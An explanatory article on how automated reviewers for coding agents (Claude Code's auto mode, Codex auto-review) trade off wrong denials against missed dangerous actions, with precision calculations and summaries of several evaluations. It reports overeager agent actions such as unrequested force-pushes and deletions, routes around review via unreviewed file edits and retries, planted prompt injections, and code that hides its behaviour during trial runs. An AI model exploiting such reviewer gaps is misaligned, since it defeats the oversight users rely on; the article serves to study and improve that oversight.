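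Waiting helps because more evidence can arrive. Suppose an attacker has hijacked one agent session in 10,000, and a filter flags 95 percent of checks on hijacked sessions and 1 percent of checks on normal ones. After one flag, the chance that the session is hijacked is about 1 percent. After two independent flags, it is about 47 percent, and after three, about 99 percent. But a planted instruction may need only one tool call to send out a password, which would happen before the second flag. Waiting therefore works for an agent only if the software pauses the risky action while it gathers more evidence.

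Akinrele and Gowda suggest a graded response, in which a filter passes uncertain cases to a more expensive model or a person. In the million-call example, the filter could block calls that score above the high threshold and send those between the two thresholds for a second check. That middle group contains 15 attacks and about 9,000 harmless calls. If a second check costs a hundredth as much as a false block and makes no mistakes, catching each of those 15 attacks costs the equivalent of about six false blocks instead of 600.

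Limiting a second check to items with middling scores works only if the filter gives its doubtful items such scores. In the DeBERTa-v3 run that Shire and Kim examined, only about 5 percent of the harmless security prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.9. A second check limited to that range would have missed nearly all of the filter's false positives.

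## How do Claude Code and Codex keep false positives low, and what do they miss?

Both coding agents let most actions run without review, which keeps wrong denials rare. When a reviewer does wrongly deny an action, the agent can often finish the task another way, so the error does little harm. But dangerous actions get through if they are never sent to the reviewer, if the reviewer wrongly treats them as authorised by the user, or if the danger lies in code that isn't shown to the reviewer.

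### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode is the Claude Code setting that replaces permission prompts with an automatic tool-call reviewer. Anthropic made it the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November. Anthropic describes three routes an action can take:

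1. Actions on an allow list run immediately. The built-in list covers tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search code. Users can add rules of their own, but auto mode suspends any rule that would permit arbitrary code, such as one allowing every Python command.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because developers can inspect them later through version control, which records changes to a project.
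3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

The reviewer is a language model that works in two stages. The fast stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, a slower reasoning stage examines the same material step by step and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the fast stage, so the slower one rarely runs.

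The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve an action, or the tools' outputs, which could contain planted instructions. But leaving these out also removes useful evidence. For example, if the agent tries to delete a job the user never named, the reviewer can't check whether the agent found the job's name in a search or made it up.

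Anthropic also tested the reviewer with explanations and outputs included, and it did worse on overeager actions. When the reviewer saw only tool calls, it missed fewer of them but blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

The reviewer's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block. Anthropic's current documentation divides them into hard and soft rules. Users can override the soft rules by requesting a specific action, but not the hard rules, which cover data theft. For example, "Force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the branch's history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

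By default, the reviewer treats only the current project and its code repositories as trusted, so it may block an upload to the company's own storage. Administrators can list other trusted destinations in plain language. Anthropic says that naming the company's code-hosting account and main internal services removes the most common false positives. This list affects only actions that involve those destinations, unlike a higher threshold.

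### What the reasoning stage gains and loses

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the fast stage alone and for both stages together:

| | Real calls wrongly denied (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The real calls came from Anthropic's employees. The overeager actions came from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The data thefts were synthetic, and many were disguised.

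The reasoning stage removed about 95 percent of the fast stage's false positives, but it also reversed about 11 percent of the correct flags on overeager actions and 4 percent of those on data thefts. Any design that blocks an action only when two filters agree makes this tradeoff.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer treated this as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

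The 17 percent figure is very uncertain because the sample is small. It corresponds to nine misses out of 52, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 30 percent. (No whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6 percent, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) The 52 actions also include only ones that somebody noticed, and dangerous actions that nobody noticed may be harder for a reviewer to recognise.

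The false-positive rate has less sampling error, since 0.4 percent of 10,000 is about 40 calls. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it determined that those 40 were harmless. If it assumed that all real traffic was harmless, some may have been correct denials.

Anthropic has also used two stages in Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for harmful requests, such as help with making chemical weapons, rather than an agent's actions. An early prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an improved version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. Its refusal rate on real traffic was 0.05 percent. That would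 still be 500 refusals in a million requests, so if fewer than 250 of the million were harmful, most of the refusals would be wrong.

### What share of auto mode's denials is right?

Anthropic's post gives error rates but not precision. With both stages, the reviewer catches 83 percent of overeager actions and denies 0.4 percent of harmless calls, for a likelihood ratio of about 208. The fast stage alone has a ratio of about 11. These ratios give the following precision:

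| Dangerous share of reviewed actions | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

If about one in 208 reviewed actions were dangerous, half of the denials by Claude Code's auto mode would be correct. File reads and project edits skip review, which raises the share of dangerous actions among those reviewed and so the share of denials that are correct.

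The uncertainty about the 17 percent miss rate hardly affects these figures. If the true miss rate were 30 percent, precision at one dangerous action in 1,000 would fall only from 17 to 15 percent.

We can use the same numbers to work out when the reasoning stage is worth having. Suppose 100 out of a million reviewed actions are dangerous. The fast stage alone would catch about 93 of them and wrongly deny about 85,000 harmless actions. Both stages together would catch 83 and wrongly deny about 4,000. Dropping the reasoning stage would therefore add about 7,800 false denials for each extra dangerous action caught, so by the cost rule it makes sense only if a miss is worse than 7,800 false denials. If each false denial delayed the agent by ten seconds, that would add up to about 22 hours, and an irreversible disaster could easily be worse. But the fast stage alone would interrupt the agent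 so often that many users would probably turn it off.

### Why a false denial costs so little

At a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 100 harmless reviewed actions has a 33 percent chance of at least one false denial, if errors are independent. Ending the session after every denial would make long tasks impractical.

When auto mode denies an action, it returns the reason to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. For example, an agent blocked from publishing a report on a public website might save it locally or ask the user where to put it.

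Auto mode asks the user to step in after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, or stops the program if no user is present. Independent false positives would almost never trigger these limits. At a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, 20 denials would take an average of 5,000 harmless actions, compared with about 235 if the fast stage ran alone. But errors can cluster. An agent that needs a server the reviewer doesn't trust may get three denials in a row, and the user then has to add the server to the trusted list or state explicitly that the agent may use it.

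Retries also give an overeager agent more chances to get a dangerous action approved. If the agent kept proposing equally dangerous versions of an action, and the reviewer missed each one with an independent probability of 17 percent, there would be a 43 percent chance that one got through before the third denial. This figure is only an illustration, because the reviewer's errors on similar actions are probably not independent and the agent has instructions not to keep proposing such versions.

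Little public evidence shows how often denials happen in ordinary work. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Gusto, a software company for small businesses, counted a denial in roughly 10 percent of sessions since mid-May 2026. She calls this evidence that the reviewer has a real effect without slowing down legitimate tasks. However, the count doesn't separate correct denials from mistaken ones. False positives alone would produce the 10 percent figure if sessions averaged about 26 reviewed actions.

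### Apollo Research's attacks

Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, mainly by giving it more information. For example, the reviewer now receives the project's version-control status before a command that could discard unsaved work. The software also checks whether a destination is public, private or trusted before code is uploaded to it.

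The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent across the attacks that Apollo had shared and those it had held back for the re-test. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted, so 7 percent isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

Anthropic published no new false-positive rate with this result, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from blocking more legitimate work. Extra information can reduce both missed attacks and false positives, but a reviewer would also miss fewer attacks if it simply became stricter.

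### Ambiguous requests and unreviewed edits

An independent test produced far worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in simulated environments and examined the 253 actions it attempted that would change something. The requests were to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clean up stored files, and they ranged from exact commands to hints such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each environment also contained similar items that Claude Code had no permission to touch.

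| | Denied | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Safe actions | 22 | 89 | 111 |
| Total | 49 | 204 | 253 |

Auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the dangerous actions and denied 19.8 percent of the safe ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate is 74 to 87 percent, after accounting for several actions coming from the same request.

Of these 49 denials, 27 (55 percent) were right. A reviewer that denied actions at random would have had about the same precision, because 56 percent of all the actions were dangerous. That high base rate explains why the precision is above the 17 percent calculated earlier. The likelihood ratio was 0.96, so overall a denial carried almost no information about whether an action was dangerous. If one action in 1,000 had been dangerous, about one denial in 1,000 would have been right.

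Auto mode's results differed between tasks, which the overall figures don't show. When the agent was cancelling jobs, auto mode denied 15 of 32 dangerous actions and 6 of 57 safe ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. When the agent was restarting services, auto mode denied only 1 of 4 dangerous actions and 13 of 40 safe ones. Some of those false positives were repeats, because after a denial the agent retried the services one at a time, and each retry counted as a new action.

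Part of the high miss rate comes from actions that the reviewer never received. The agent often couldn't find the command it needed, so it edited the file in the project folder that recorded the jobs or stored items. Auto mode allows such edits without review. There were 93 edits, of which 51 were dangerous. Leaving them out lowers the miss rate but raises the false-positive rate:

| Actions counted | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions denied |
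|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the reviewer received | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

In these simulations, changing the file was equivalent to deleting the items it listed. In a real project, the change would do similar harm only if other software acted on the file, as when a company manages its servers through configuration files. A developer who checked the change before that happened could still undo it.

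Most of the remaining misses are due to ambiguity, which the researchers introduced on purpose. An unauthorised action in this test differed from an authorised one only in its target. The reviewer was more likely to deny broad commands than precise ones, although a precise command can still delete a colleague's branch. On production systems, it caught more dangerous actions but also denied 34.8 percent of safe ones, compared with 9.2 percent elsewhere.

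Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because the two tests used different kinds of dangerous action. They ran each request once, with an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a version of Claude Code that predates the changes Anthropic announced in August. A language model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. That much disagreement can't explain a miss rate of 81 percent.

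On balance, auto mode still helped slightly on these tasks. The agent safely completed 32.8 percent of them with auto mode and 29.7 percent without any permission checks.

### Ordinary tasks with unnecessary calls

On AgentDojo's simulated office and banking tasks, auto mode denied far fewer legitimate actions. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) generated tool calls that each task needed or could reasonably use, along with calls it didn't need, and had Claude Code propose them one at a time. Over three runs, auto mode refused 4 to 8 of 316 legitimate calls, or 1.3 to 2.5 percent. The agent completed 89.0 percent of the tasks with auto mode and 92.4 percent without it.

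Auto mode refused fewer legitimate calls than any of the other four defences in the comparison, but it also allowed more unnecessary ones. Weighted by potential harm, it allowed 30 percent of unnecessary calls, while the others allowed 8 to 13 percent in their standard configurations. It would also have permitted every call needed for 74 of 581 planted attacks, or 13 percent, if the agent had attempted them.

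The 30 percent isn't a miss rate in the usual sense, because Anthropic designed auto mode to stop harmful actions, not unnecessary ones, and an unnecessary call can be as harmless as checking an account balance. The 13 percent is more worrying, because those calls would carry out an attack. But that figure measures only the reviewer, and in real use the agent would also have to follow the planted instruction.

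### Danger hidden in the code a command runs

A reviewer that receives only the request and the command can't always predict what the command will do. For example, "make clean" runs whatever instructions the project's Makefile contains. These normally delete temporary files, but they could delete the source code. Auto mode's reviewer doesn't receive tool outputs, so it may not have the Makefile's contents even if the agent has read the file.

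*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request, command and files, but in one the tool also deleted or overwrote a file it shouldn't have touched. With auto mode on, harm occurred in 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks, and auto mode blocked the command in 3.9 percent of the safe ones.

If a reviewer receives identical information about a dangerous task and a safe one, changing its threshold can only make it stricter or more lenient with both. Wu and colleagues showed this with a reviewer that received the whole conversation but had no information about what the command had done. Harm occurred in only 17.6 percent of the dangerous tasks, but the reviewer also blocked 61.8 percent of the safe ones.

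Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the environment, records what the command changes, and gives the reviewer a short report. If the reviewer denies the command, Caper restores the earlier state. When they used Caper inside Claude Code in place of auto mode's reviewer, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7 to 6.9 percent, and the share of safe tasks wrongly blocked fell from 3.9 to 2.0 percent.

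The comparison favours Caper somewhat, since the researchers designed both the system and the test. They also ran auto mode's reviewer on an OpenAI model instead of one of Anthropic's. Caper can't undo effects outside the isolated environment, such as a sent email, so it must block network access during the trial run. An attacker could also write code that acts harmlessly when it detects a trial. Still, changing the information given to the reviewer reduced both kinds of error, which moving a threshold can't do.

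### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex sends fewer kinds of action to its reviewer. The agent works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands, but normally can't use the network. OpenAI's product documentation page *Auto-review* explains that the agent must request permission to go beyond these limits, and a separate Codex agent approves or denies the request.

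The Codex reviewer receives some of the tool outputs that Anthropic withholds from its own reviewer. These outputs give it more evidence about where a file name or address came from, but they also expose it to planted instructions. It can look up missing information but seldom does. It doesn't receive the main agent's hidden reasoning.

After a denial, the agent must find a substantially safer approach or ask the user. Codex stops the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews in the same turn. Users can approve one retry of a specific denied action, but the reviewer examines it again and can still deny it.

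Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report these results from OpenAI:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests to leave the sandbox that the reviewer approved | 99.1% |
| All actions that could proceed, including those inside the sandbox | 99.93% |
| Synthetic overeager actions denied | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections denied | 99.3% |

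The last figure covers only injections that try to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Detection falls to 90.2 percent when destructive deletions, data tampering and the other categories are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, an outside test, turning the reviewer on reduced successful attacks by only 69 percent. Some of those attacks may have used actions that Codex doesn't send for review.

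### One count, several false-positive rates

The two approval figures for Codex come from the same kind of traffic but imply very different false-positive rates. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

| What the rate counts | Calculation | Result |
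|---|---|---|
| Denials per reviewed request | 7 / 720 | 0.97% |
| Denials per action | 7 / 10,000 | 0.07% |
| Stops for the user per action | 3 / 10,000 | 0.03% |

Even if all seven denials were wrong, the most useful rate would depend on what we want to measure. The first describes the reviewer's judgement, the second how often a denial disrupts the agent, and the third how often the user has to step in. Dividing by all actions makes the first rate fourteen times smaller, although the reviewer's decisions are the same. Anthropic's 0.4 percent is hard to compare with these rates because its post doesn't make clear whether the 10,000 calls included ones that skip review.

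Precision has to be calculated from rates that share a denominator. If one in 1,000 reviewed requests were dangerous, then with 90.3 percent detection and a 0.9 percent false-positive rate, about 9 percent of the reviewer's denials would be correct. Using 0.07 percent instead of 0.9 percent would wrongly raise that figure to 56 percent.

The detection rate has the same problem, because the 90.3 percent applies only to actions that reach the reviewer. If half of all dangerous actions took place inside the sandbox, Codex would deny about 45 percent of the total. The sandbox limits the damage, but an agent can still delete the user's work in the folder it is allowed to edit. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests would never have reached its reviewer.

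### When users' approvals serve as the answer key

OpenAI measured the 99.1 percent approval rate on requests that its employees had already approved, so the reviewer refused 0.9 percent of them. That 0.9 percent is the false-positive rate only if every request the employees approved was harmless.

People clearly do approve dangerous requests. Trębacz and colleagues give careless approval as a reason for building the reviewer, and testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands they were shown. Suppose OpenAI's employees were equally careless, and the reviewer denied 90.3 percent of the dangerous requests they approved. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, about 9 percent of the apparent false positives (requests that employees approved but the reviewer denied) would be correct denials. If one in 100 were dangerous, about 87 percent would be.

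The label can also make the reviewer's false-positive rate look lower than it is. People sometimes reject harmless requests, for example because a command looks alarming, and those requests drop out of the sample. If the reviewer tends to deny the same requests, its true false-positive rate is higher than 0.9 percent. To settle the question, someone would have to investigate what the denied requests would have done, which wouldn't take long with only about nine denials per 1,000 requests.
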